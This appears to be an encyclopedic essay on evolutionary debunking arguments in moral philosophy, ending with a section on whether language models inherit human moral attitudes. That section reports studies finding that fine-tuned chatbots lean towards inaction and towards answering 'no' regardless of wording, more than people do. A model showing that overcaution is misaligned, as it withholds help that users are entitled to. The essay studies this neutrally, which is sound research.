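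So far, beliefs about reasons for belief look just like moral beliefs. But if evolution undermines them, it also undermines the principle that we should give up a belief when we discover it has a bad origin. Street can say that she is only showing what follows if realism is true. Vavova replies that Street still has to show that it follows, and that she can't do this without claims about reasons that, by her own argument, the realist has no grounds to accept.

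Koon tests this objection on another case. Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that someone has given him a drug that distorts all his thinking about what people ought to do or believe. He decides to suspend judgement on those questions. The objection implies that Eric should keep his new moral opinions, because the drug also gives him reason to distrust the principle that tells him to drop them. This is absurd, because Eric is in a worse position than if the drug had distorted only his moral thinking, and the extra distortion can't make it reasonable for him to keep his moral opinions.

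The example shows that a realist can't defend her moral beliefs by pointing out that the argument also threatens her beliefs about evidence. Koon adds that an antirealist about both morality and evidence can consistently use truths about evidence to criticise moral realism, because if those truths depend on our own standards, it is no mystery that we know them.

The two subjects may also differ. Biologists have a fairly developed account of how moral instincts helped people cooperate, but Koon admits that we know next to nothing about how our standards of evidence evolved. These standards may have helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or agree with their group. His argument doesn't depend on this ignorance, because on either hypothesis selection would have favoured the standards for something other than grasping independent truths about reasons.

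### How constructivism removes the coincidence

Street responds by rejecting independent truths about value. Berker describes her view, which she calls *Humean constructivism*, roughly as follows. You have conclusive reason to do something if you judge that you do, and doing it doesn't conflict with anything you more deeply judge that you have reason to do. Suppose Beth judges that she should eat a bowl of chilli, not knowing that it contains peanuts, which would kill her. If she judges more deeply that she has reason to live a long life, she has conclusive reason not to eat it, whatever she thinks at the moment.

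People can therefore be wrong about their reasons, but evolution can't have led them all away from an independent truth. If selection had given us the feelings of lions, our deepest judgements would have been different, and so would our reasons. In Street's analogy of a boat drifting towards Bermuda, the right destination depends on where we most deeply want to go, so there is no independent destination that we could all have missed.

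A drawback of Street's antirealism is that a person with horrible values may have reason to do horrible things. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun and has no other value that counts against it. On Street's view, he has conclusive reason to torture them. A constructivist can say that the rest of us have every reason to stop him, and that real people are rarely like this. The historical Caligula, for example, was murdered by his guards, so he had at least one reason to be less cruel if he wanted to stay alive. But most people think torture is wrong because of what its victims suffer, and that their suffering gives Caligula a reason to stop even if he is safe from his guards and will never care.

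### Does constructivism face the same challenge?

Berker argues that Street hasn't escaped her own challenge. On Street's view, what each person has reason to do depends on that person's own deepest judgements. The reasons of Beth's neighbour are therefore as independent of Beth's mind as any realist's moral facts. Evolution may have given Beth and her neighbour similar values, but people disagree a great deal, and Street also makes judgements about the reasons of imaginary creatures with a different evolutionary history.

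Street can answer that Beth could find out what her neighbour values and then apply the constructivist principle. Berker points out that a realist can give a similar answer with a different principle. If Beth knows that suffering gives people a reason to relieve it, she can observe that someone is suffering and infer that there is a reason to help. In both cases Beth needs to know the right principle and some observable facts, and it makes no difference whether those facts are about anyone's attitudes.

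So we have to ask how anyone knows the constructivist principle. Street thinks we don't need particular values to reach it, so an alien with entirely different values could become a constructivist by following the same arguments. Berker doubts this, partly because an alien whose firmest conviction was that a coherent Caligula has no reason to torture anyone would reject constructivism. Constructivists also have to say which of two conflicting judgements is deeper. Street says this depends on how strongly a person holds a judgement and how central it is to her other values, but people could reasonably disagree about how to weigh strength against centrality.

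Street adds that constructivism follows from everyone's values, so it is true by its own standard. Berker compares this to defending a theory on which begging the question is not a fallacy. A defender of that theory could say it is true because it is true, and would make no mistake by the theory's own standard, but this should not convince anyone else.

Koon thinks Berker's version of the challenge lacks evidence. Our moral instincts quite obviously influence the judgement that pain is bad, but nobody knows which mental faculties lead philosophers to constructivism, or whether selection shaped them. This is a fair answer to the claim that evolution undermines constructivism, but not knowing the origin of the constructivist principle gives us no positive reason to believe it. Elizabeth Tropman has also argued that if debunking arguments succeed against realism, they can be used against constructivism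 too.

Vavova goes further and doubts that the challenge is specific to realism. Her version of the argument needs only the claim that morality is about more than what is adaptive. Many antirealists accept this, since what we would value on reflection may be very different from what helps us reproduce. But a constructivist knows how to look for her mistakes, by examining which of her values survive reflection. So she has an advantage over the realist if her principle is correct, but as with Copp's theory, she can't use this conditional as evidence that it is.

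### Does evolution matter at all?

Berker concludes that evolution does little to show that value depends on our minds. Street's alien could have come into existence five minutes ago, without evolving, and still ask why whatever caused its values had led it to true ones. Berker thinks this is the old problem of how to justify our basic faculties without using them, and that antirealists can't solve it either.

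He thinks realists can answer the strictly evolutionary part of Street's argument piecemeal. They might say that evolution misled us about incest being inherently wrong, use a third factor to explain why we are right about pain, and treat our judgements about what makes things right or wrong as a by-product of general reasoning. But to decide which explanation applies to which belief, they must first ask which beliefs seem true on reflection, and a raider could sort his own beliefs in the same way.

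Berker also underestimates how much the details of a belief's origin matter. Koon mentions that our standards of evidence might have come from a general-purpose mechanism whose function is to produce true beliefs about any subject, and that this origin would give debunkers no argument against those standards. If we discovered that our moral beliefs came from such a mechanism, we would have much less reason to worry about them than if they came from instincts that selection favoured because they promoted cooperation. Biology can therefore make the philosophical problem more or less serious, even though the problem is older than Darwin.

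### Realism without a hidden truth

Some philosophers want to keep most realist claims without the metaphysics that causes the trouble. T. M. Scanlon holds that truths about reasons form their own domain and need no support from outside it. *Reason monolithism* (2023) grants that his view works without any tracking relation and so avoids Street's dilemma as she stated it. But it objects that he assumes the faculty of reason could have taken only one form, an assumption it considers as scientifically implausible as the tracking account. If creatures could reason well in different ways and reach different conclusions about value, Scanlon would have to explain why our way leads to the truth.

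Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start instead from the expressivist idea that moral judgements express attitudes. They are *quasi-realists*, because they think an expressivist can still say that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. When Blackburn says that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if we all approved of it, he is condemning the kicking in an imagined world where everyone approves of it, rather than describing a further fact.

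Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists can't accept independent truths about value and also escape the debunking argument. She imagines two people, Ann and Ben, whose values differ but who agree that there are such truths. If quasi-realists agree too, she can ask them how evolution is related to those truths. Either it pushed us towards them or it didn't, and she thinks quasi-realists can't explain any better than realists how it could have done so.

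Blackburn replies that Street infers a mysterious object from a harmless agreement. Ann and Ben each think that some things would be wrong even if people approved of them, though they may disagree about which. It doesn't follow that there is a single "independent truth" that no one might be able to discover. He says we have to judge particular cases to find out whether evolution led us towards moral truth. He is sure that happiness is better than misery and that sympathy is good, so if evolution helped to make him value happiness and sympathy, it helped lead him towards moral truth in those cases.

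Street would say that Blackburn's answer repeats the circular defence of the chairs, and Berker classes it with third-factor accounts. Blackburn accepts that he is reasoning from inside his own values, but he denies that we could judge values from anywhere else. He also accuses Street of inconsistency. He argues that because she admits people can be wrong about value until they have reflected enough, she too must think that some things are wrong even if people believe otherwise.

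This accusation misses part of Street's view. She allows that the truth can differ from what someone currently believes, but not from what follows from all of that person's values. She thinks scepticism follows only if the truth is independent of those values too. Blackburn, the quasi-realist, goes further and says that even a perfectly coherent Caligula is mistaken about torture, which Street can't say. If that remark only expresses Blackburn's opposition to torture, there is no hidden fact that evolution might have led him to miss. But Caligula could express his approval of torture in the same way, by saying that Blackburn is mistaken. A realist wants something to settle which of them is right. Blackburn thinks we settle it by arguing about torture, and that nothing more is needed.

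## Can debunking be confined to some moral beliefs?

Philosophers who argue about torture or trolley problems usually want to know what is right, not whether moral realism is true. Some of them appeal to evolution because it seems to offer a way to discredit an opponent's intuitions when both sides have run out of reasons. A global debunking argument would discredit their own intuitions too, so they need one that undermines only some moral beliefs.

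### What a selective argument needs

Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, divides such an argument into three premises. Applied to the footbridge case, in which most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, they are roughly:

1. If we have good reason to think that some process caused a judgement, and would have caused it even if the judgement were false, then the judgement no longer supports the belief we base on it.
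2. We have good reason to think this about the judgement that pushing the man is wrong.
3. We have no good reason to think this about the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

The third premise claims only that we have no good reason to think the judgement about five deaths comes from an unreliable source, not that the source is reliable. Cosker-Rowland relies on this to answer Regina Rini, who argues that selective debunking leads to an infinite regress. Rini thinks that once you learn that some of your moral judgements are unreliable, you have to check the judgement you used to learn this, then whatever you used to check it, and so on. Cosker-Rowland replies that you don't need to prove each judgement reliable. If you discover that some of your perceptions are misleading, and you check the others for the same fault and find none, you can stop worrying about the others.

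A debunking argument also targets a person's grounds for a belief, so it need not affect others who hold the same belief on different grounds. Blake reads some data on virtual reality therapy for anxiety and finds it convincing. She then learns that the experimenters had primed half the participants to find it convincing, and they won't tell her which half she was in. This undermines her justification for her belief. But Alice, who took no part in the experiment and has read all the evidence, can go on believing the same thing. Someone might likewise reject pushing the man because she accepts Kant's Categorical Imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means. Debunking her gut reaction would leave this reason intact, unless, as Kahane points out, she accepts the Imperative only because it agrees with such reactions.

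### Pushing a man and throwing a switch

Greene's case against deontology began with brain scans. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Greene, Sommerville, Nystrom and two colleagues reported two experiments, each with nine volunteers who judged 60 dilemmas while in a scanner. Some dilemmas involved harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case. Others involved less personal harm, as in the switch case, or had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or train. When people considered direct harm, brain areas associated with emotion were more active and areas associated with working memory were less active. The researchers concluded that moral dilemmas differ in how much they engage emotion, and that this influences how people judge them.

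They also found that people took longer to approve of direct harm than to condemn it, as though they had to overcome a first reaction. A later reanalysis traced this difference to a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly condemned the harm.

The scans can't show that the emotion is misleading, because a scanner would also record anger at real injustice. Greene and Singer therefore also rely on the claim that the reaction is an evolved aversion to violence at close range. Singer contrasts this aversion with the judgement that five deaths are a greater tragedy than one. He thinks that judgement doesn't come from our evolutionary past, because caring about the deaths of strangers would not have helped anyone reproduce.

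The behavioural evidence is much broader. In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022) repeated in 45 countries some experiments that Greene and others published in 2009. The experiments varied whether the agent pushes the victim with his own muscles, which is called *personal force*, and whether he intends the harm as a means of saving the others. In every cultural group, personal force made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice. In Western countries its effect also depended on whether the agent intended the harm, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups.

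Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found something similar in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. The pattern of preferences was the same everywhere, but its strength varied a lot between countries. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to find new friends and partners. This may be because refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person look trustworthy, which matters more when she can't easily replace the people around her. That would be a present-day social cause, so even a universal reaction doesn't prove Greene's story about ancestral violence.

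Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that the science contributes much less than it seems to. The best version of the argument goes something like this:

1. Our reaction to the footbridge case depends on whether the agent uses personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference.
3. So our reaction depends on something that makes no moral difference.
4. So our reaction is not a good reason to think that pushing the man is wrong.

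The second step is an intuition about which features of an act matter. Singer relies on it when he dismisses the difference between ancient and modern ways of killing. Berker thinks the moral conclusion depends on this intuition and the neuroscience is irrelevant. If Greene and Singer instead argue that our reaction is untrustworthy simply because it is emotional or evolved, Berker thinks the inference is bad. An evolved emotion may be right, as a parent's horror at a child's injury presumably is.

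Berker is right about the scans, which don't appear in the argument. But the first step still needs evidence. Few people who object to pushing the man would say they object because it involves using muscles, and they might never have found out that this matters to them without experiments that changed only that feature.

The second step is also less controversial than it might seem, since few deontologists think that personal force matters morally. They usually point out instead that pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if nobody were on the other track. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, explains that the two standard cases differ in both respects, and that people object most when the agent both intends the harm and uses personal force.

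Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of people object to pushing the man, 40 per cent object to dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor with a switch, and 20 per cent object to diverting the trolley towards him. Personal force would explain 30 of the 50 points between pushing and diverting. But the trapdoor, like pushing, uses the man's body to stop the trolley, and the remaining 20 points might reflect an objection to that. The experiments would then give reason to think that pushing is not much worse than the trapdoor. To discredit the rest of the objection, Greene and Singer would need to show that using someone as a means doesn't matter, which deontologists deny.

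### Impartial benevolence

Singer later made a more ambitious argument with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had found two principles equally convincing: that a person should pursue her own good, and that everyone's good matters equally "from the point of view of the universe". He never found a way to choose between them when they conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that facts about evolution provide one.

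One of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's tests for trusting an intuition is that nobody can plausibly explain it as the result of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth. Concern for oneself and one's children fails this test. They argue that universal benevolence passes, because selection would not have led us to care about strangers for their own sake. Even the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who think that selection can favour whole groups, expect it to produce "within-group niceness and between-group nastiness". De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we know about benevolence through reason, which evolved to solve practical problems but also lets us recognise truths that don't help us survive. If they are right, we can know at least one independent moral truth, which would also answer Street.

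Their explanation of egoism has a weak point. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, agrees that selection plausibly made us prioritize our own good and that of our relatives, but an egoist believes we have reason to promote *only* our own good. Someone who lived by this belief in a small community that depended on cooperation would probably have done badly, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism.

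Belief in universal benevolence may also have an origin that undermines it. Folke Tersman suggests that it is a legacy of Christianity, and Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that it is as open to debunking as egoism. Cofnas (2020) offers a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes how people could have come to believe in universal benevolence without its being true. On Cosker-Rowland's account, debunking requires good reason to think that such an explanation is the actual one. This requirement protects universal benevolence for now, but it can also protect a belief merely because nobody has studied its origin closely.

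Cosker-Rowland raises another difficulty, which is harder for Singer to avoid. Many people find it self-evident that they have a strong reason not to kill an innocent stranger, whatever good might come of it. If selection would never have led us to care about strangers for their own sake, then it explains neither this intuition nor universal benevolence, and both survive debunking. But deontologists rely on this kind of intuition, which also applies to pushing the stranger off the footbridge.

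Singer could reply that our aversion to violence evolved among people who knew one another and now extends to strangers by mistake. That is plausible, but concern for other people's welfare could have spread from relatives to strangers by the same kind of mistake, and then selection would help explain universal benevolence too.

### Humans and other animals

Most people also believe that a human being's interests matter more than the similar interests of an animal. In 2022, Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, offered a debunking argument against this belief:

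1. The main evidence that humans matter more is our intuition that they do.
2. This intuition is a by-product of tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders.
3. Tribalism is a bad guide to who matters.
4. So the intuition does not justify the belief.

The third step is a moral judgement, as Berker would point out. But Jaquet's opponents generally accept it, because they think that racists are wrong about who matters and that tribalism helps explain their mistake. An argument against particular moral beliefs can use any moral premise that both sides share, whereas someone who attacks all moral beliefs can't take any for granted.

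A parent who thinks she owes more to her own children than to strangers may object that favouring one's own isn't always a mistake. But she can accept that other parents owe more to theirs. The belief about humans is different because it ranks humans above animals from everyone's point of view. If every group tended to rank itself first in this way, nearly all of them would be wrong, so the tendency would be poor evidence for any of the rankings.

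The second step is harder to establish. Psychologists have found that people who favour humans over animals most strongly tend to show more racial and sexual prejudice, as we would expect if these attitudes had a common source. But the correlation doesn't show that tribalism causes the belief about humans in people who have no such prejudices. Their belief may rest instead on differences between human and animal lives, such as our ability to make long-term plans.

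Researchers could test this by asking people to compare a human and an animal with similar mental abilities. If people still strongly favoured the human, a difference in abilities couldn't explain why. Tribalism would then be a better explanation, though not the only one, since people who eat meat but dislike the thought of harming animals also have a motive to believe animals matter less.

### Does selective debunking turn into the global kind?

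Kahane doubts that debunkers can confine their argument to the beliefs they want to debunk. Utilitarians say we should extend the concern we feel for our relatives to everyone. Kahane compares this to telling a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting the grass in one backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for our relatives, extending it to strangers can't make that concern justified.

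Greene finds it uncomfortable to insist that neglecting distant children is justified while admitting that he neglects them because of an accident of evolution. Kahane also points out that an egoist could be just as uncomfortable about sacrificing his own welfare because an accident of evolution makes him sensitive to other people's needs. Showing that distance doesn't matter doesn't settle whether we should care about everyone or about no one. Jaquet's argument has the same limitation. If it succeeds, animals may matter more than we thought, or humans may matter less.

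De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that universal benevolence isn't an extension of anything, because we grasp it directly by reason. Kahane's second objection applies wherever the principle came from. Universal benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. Utilitarians usually fill that gap with the belief that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, and hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution. Selection could not have favoured partiality without some such belief, since a disposition to put your children first is useless unless you have a view about what is good for them. So if evolution discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad.

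De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being is equally open to debunking, we can go back to choosing between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to cult members resuming a debate about why their leader is great after learning that he brainwashed them all into thinking he is. They should instead conclude that they have no reason to think he is great.

A utilitarian might say instead that careful thought confirms that suffering is bad, or might use a third-factor account like Skarsaune's. But a mother could defend her belief that she owes more to her own children in the same ways. Giving up realism wouldn't help either, because it would protect both beliefs from the debunking argument. Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't use evolution to debunk partiality while keeping the belief that suffering is bad. Some theories of the good life might survive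 the argument, such as one on which it consists in celibate communion with God, but few utilitarians would want to adopt them.

Cosker-Rowland thinks that some selective arguments can avoid this problem. *Internalists* about reasons hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of her desires. Some accept this because they think reasons for action should depend on what a person wants, just as reasons for belief depend on what she already believes. Accepting this analogy seems unlikely to have helped anyone leave descendants. People also want things that are bad for their families, such as fame or the freedom to paint, so selection probably wouldn't have favoured a belief that we should satisfy all our desires. An internalist can therefore debunk deontological reasons that don't depend on anyone's desires without debunking her own view.

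Cosker-Rowland suggests that utilitarians could borrow this idea. If a person's good consists in getting what they want, then universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's desires, and we don't need to rely on an intuition that pain is bad. Kahane, however, thinks evolution can explain beliefs about the value of satisfying desires nearly as easily as beliefs about pain. Both may be right, since Kahane is talking about why most people hold such beliefs and Cosker-Rowland about the arguments a few philosophers give for them. The proposal would protect the belief from debunking only for people who hold it because of those arguments, and they would still have to show that the arguments are good.

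### Evidence from experiments

Stories about prehistory are especially likely to debunk more than intended, because they are best at explaining very general attitudes, such as our concern for ourselves, our children and our own pain. Every familiar moral theory builds on some of these attitudes. An experiment can isolate a narrower cause by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

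The order in which people read trolley cases is a good example. People who consider the footbridge case first are less willing to approve of throwing the switch afterwards. Utilitarians and deontologists agree that the order of the questions doesn't affect whether throwing the switch is permissible, so neither side needs a disputed moral premise to make the debunking argument. The effect also doesn't cast doubt on everything else we believe, because nobody's belief that it is wrong to torture people for fun depends on which question came first.

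Experiments on group loyalty are similar. The psychologist Henri Tajfel told schoolboys that he had grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but he had assigned them at random. When he asked them to divide money between other boys, they tended to favour members of their own group. Group membership influenced their choices, though nobody thinks it made either group more deserving.

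Results like these support modest conclusions. An order effect shows that we should be less confident about the switch case, but not which order leads people to the right answer. We can also infer little from it about someone who has considered both cases many times and has an argument for her view. Kahane allows that if evolution influenced some of our moral beliefs more than others, we should lower our confidence in each to match. The same seems right for biases found in the laboratory, with the advantage that psychologists can measure their size.

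An experiment could strengthen Jaquet's argument. Researchers could lead some people to think of humans and animals as rival groups and others to think of them as members of one group, while giving everyone the same information about what animals feel and understand. If the second set of people valued animals much more, tribalism would explain part of the gap between how much people value humans and animals. Any remaining gap would need a different explanation, which might be a good reason for ranking humans higher.

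## Do AI systems trained on human data inherit adaptive attitudes in place of moral truth?

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on text written by people. If natural selection gave people attitudes that were useful whether or not they were true, a model trained on that text may reproduce those attitudes, even though it has no ancestors who had to feed their young or defend their group.

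### The inheritance argument

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This produces a *base model*. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a system built to predict words tends to replicate the most common patterns of word use.

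In *fine-tuning*, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and gives answers they consider good. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write principles and have another model judge the answers by them.

The inheritance argument goes like this:

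1. Selection and culture shaped what people say about right and wrong, and which answers they prefer.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write.
3. Fine-tuning rewards it for giving answers that people prefer, or that meet standards people wrote.
4. Neither stage rewards a moral answer for being true, except where people's words or preferences already favour the truth.
5. So any connection between a model's moral outputs and moral truth runs through human attitudes.

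The conclusion doesn't imply that the outputs are false, or even unreliable. A model's claims about Waterloo also come from human writing, and they are usually right because the writers had witnesses and dispatches. The argument therefore adds nothing to the case against moral belief. Models can learn true moral beliefs from us if human moral beliefs track the truth, but they have no other source for them.

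In some other subjects, developers can check a model's answers without relying on human opinion. They can run a program the model has written to see whether it works, or have a computer check each step of a proof. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that parents ought to care for their children.

A model might also combine premises that people accept to reach a conclusion that nobody has drawn. The conclusion would go beyond existing attitudes, but its premises would still come from those attitudes. McKay made the same point about human reflection. FitzPatrick could answer that people have written down good moral reasons as well as evolved reactions, and that a model trained on their books can learn from both.

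### Four views of what a model inherits

If a model produces the sentence "Parents ought to care for their children," whether we should trust that claim depends on how humans came to believe it.

If natural selection shaped human moral attitudes without tracking moral truth, then human text matches moral truth only by luck. Training a model on more of that text would make it a better guide to human opinion without making it more reliable about morality.

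Copp thinks evolved moral beliefs are close enough to the truth for reflection to improve them. If so, a model trained on human text starts roughly as close to the truth as we do and might help us reflect. But on Copp's theory, moral truth depends on the needs of a particular society, and the training text represents societies unevenly. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations. Such a model might recommend one society's moral code to another whose circumstances differ.

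If a third factor explains why our moral beliefs match the truth, it also explains why a model's copies of those beliefs are true. But it doesn't explain attitudes the model didn't copy from us. If fine-tuning gave the model a new attitude because users complained less about cautious answers, selection for survival wouldn't explain why that attitude was correct, and a realist would need another third factor.

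AI models are most likely to track moral truth if constructivism is true. On that view, a person's reasons follow from her own deepest values, and what people write is evidence of what they value. A model that knew how much Beth wanted to live, and that her chilli contained peanuts, to which she is allergic, could correctly tell her not to eat it. However, training blends the values of millions of people, and the result may not match any one person's values.

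### The judge and the copyist

A model's agreement with us may not count as an independent second opinion. Suppose you start at even odds on a moral claim, and a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time tells you it is true. Your confidence rises to 0.70. If a second judge, equally reliable and independent of the first, agrees, the odds become 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, and your confidence rises to about 0.84.

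If the second judge is instead a copyist who writes down whatever the first judge said, she would agree whether the claim was true or false, so your confidence stays at 0.70.

A model may be somewhere between copying and judging independently. If the second person copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for herself with the same 70 per cent reliability, her agreement raises your confidence only to about 0.75.

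The trolley cases illustrate the danger. *A moral Turing test* describes giving the dilemmas from Greene's research to two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Like people, the models were less willing to sacrifice someone when it meant pushing him. A language model has no evolved aversion to violence at close range, but people wrote its training text, and many of them have discussed this dilemma. Its answer therefore should not count as further support for the view that pushing is worse.

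Agreement among several models is also weak evidence that their moral judgments are true. The Decoder reports a study by FAR AI and Columbia University that gave about 1,360 moral scenarios to 28 models and found strong overlap among the commercial ones. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that a story in it is true. Consulting a second chatbot may be only slightly more useful if both models learned from much the same text.

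We may learn more from a model's disagreement than from its agreement if the disagreement reflects independent judgment. If the half-time copyist contradicts the first judge, you know she judged for herself, and your confidence should fall back to 0.50. But models can also depart from human opinion because of how developers fine-tuned them, and some of the research on inherited bias suggests that they do.

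### Favouring one's own group

Hostility to outsiders is one of the attitudes that debunkers most often trace to selection. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 56 models. They had each model write two thousand sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify them as positive, neutral or negative.

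In the base models, "We are" sentences had 93 per cent higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, and "They are" sentences had 115 per cent higher odds of being negative. Hu and colleagues found corresponding figures of 68 and 69 per cent in human sentences from four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. Most models did not differ significantly from the human average.

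They also tested whether the training text causes the bias. When they fine-tuned several models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the figures rose from 86 and 82 per cent to 361 and 550 per cent. They then retrained one small model, GPT-2, on the same posts after removing the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them". Its bias was about as low as before the partisan training, or lower. The researchers could change a model's history and observe the result, whereas evolutionary debunkers can only speculate about what people would have believed with a different history.

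The test measures the tone of sentences, not moral judgements. Many web pages that begin "We are" are advertisements, and a company that praises its own staff isn't necessarily hostile to anyone. The models are also old. Still, the study gives good evidence that models pick up the attitudes of the people who wrote their training text, wherever those attitudes came from.

### Preferring to do nothing

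People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared this bias in people and language models. They first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

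Thirteen of the 22 scenarios were moral dilemmas, about matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and in these the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought, and here the models were more altruistic than people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

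Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction in models, and a tendency in most of them to answer "no" however a question was worded. If your roommate needed help while you were on an important call, for example, these models would lean towards "no" whether you asked if you should leave the call or if you should stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

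Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from (Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model and Centaur, a version other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not.

The base model did not show omission bias, which counts against a simple version of the inheritance argument in which models copy the bias from human text. The bias seems to have come from fine-tuning, perhaps because the people who rate answers prefer cautious advice. Their preferences may have produced a model more biased than they are. The comparison involved only one family of models, so other models may have acquired the bias differently.

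A newer test uses pairs of situations with the same two outcomes. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In one version, a friend will kill it if you ask him to. In the other, he will kill it unless you stop him. Someone who answers "no" in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second.

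Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models. The share of pairs in which a model answered "no" twice ranged from 6 to 55 per cent. Larger models had a lower share than smaller ones from the same family. It was 49 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 11 per cent for one with 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest share, answered "yes" twice in 23 per cent of the pairs, so it was not simply more consistent. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the number of double "no" answers, but some of these became double "yes" answers.

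These rates would probably be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases that were especially likely to produce the bias. They also didn't compare stages of training, so they can't confirm that fine-tuning is responsible.

Answering "no" twice may not always be a mistake. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse on principle both to order a killing and to interfere with one. Lee and colleagues avoid saying whether action or inaction is morally better. The bias towards the word "no" is easier to criticise, since utilitarians and deontologists agree that the right decision about the phone call doesn't depend on whether you ask about leaving or staying.

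Wording is a problem for all research of this kind. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models changed their moral judgements when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Pairs like the two deer cases partly solve this problem, because they let researchers separate a preference for an outcome from a preference for an answer.

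### Humans before animals

Jaquet's debunking argument was about speciesism, the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for speciesism in several ways in *Speciesism in AI*.

In one study, 17 models judged whether each of 1,003 statements, such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport", was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often (49 per cent) than for meat (28 per cent), and judged the treatment of rabbits wrong much more often (69 per cent) than the treatment of sheep (27 per cent). Natural selection doesn't explain why anyone would care more about rabbits than about sheep. These differences look like Western custom, so models inherit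 a lot of culture from us as well as whatever selection contributed.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models tests that psychologists had used on people. In one test, two boats are sinking and you can save only one boat's passengers. The models nearly always saved one human, even when the other boat held a hundred dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults did, and much more strongly than children aged five to nine. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, likewise found that older models shared people's preference for saving humans over pets but tended to be more uncompromising.

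Another test bears directly on Jaquet's argument. A human and a chimpanzee are dying, there is medicine for only one, and the instructions specify how intelligent each is. In an earlier study, 296 Americans favoured the human in every comparison, even when the chimpanzee was equally or more intelligent. This is evidence that differences in mental ability don't fully explain people's preference for humans. By contrast, the seven models showed no preference when abilities were equal, and five of them chose the chimpanzee when it was more intelligent.

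This could mean that models are less prejudiced than we are, and that they save the human from the sinking boat because they give great weight to intelligence. But Jotautaitė and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. Mentioning intelligence may have led the models to give it weight, and they might have done the same with an irrelevant feature if it had been mentioned. The training text also probably included the tests, perhaps with discussion of which answers are speciesist. In that case, the models did not arrive at their disagreement with the public independently.

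Researchers have since begun to study how models behave when nobody asks them about ethics. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes MANTA, a benchmark that hides an animal welfare issue in an ordinary request, then applies three rounds of pressure to test whether the model maintains any concern it has expressed.

### What text and later training contribute

| Attitude | In base models | After fine-tuning |
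|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own group | Present in nearly all models, at about the level of human web text | Usually weaker; partisan posts make it much stronger |
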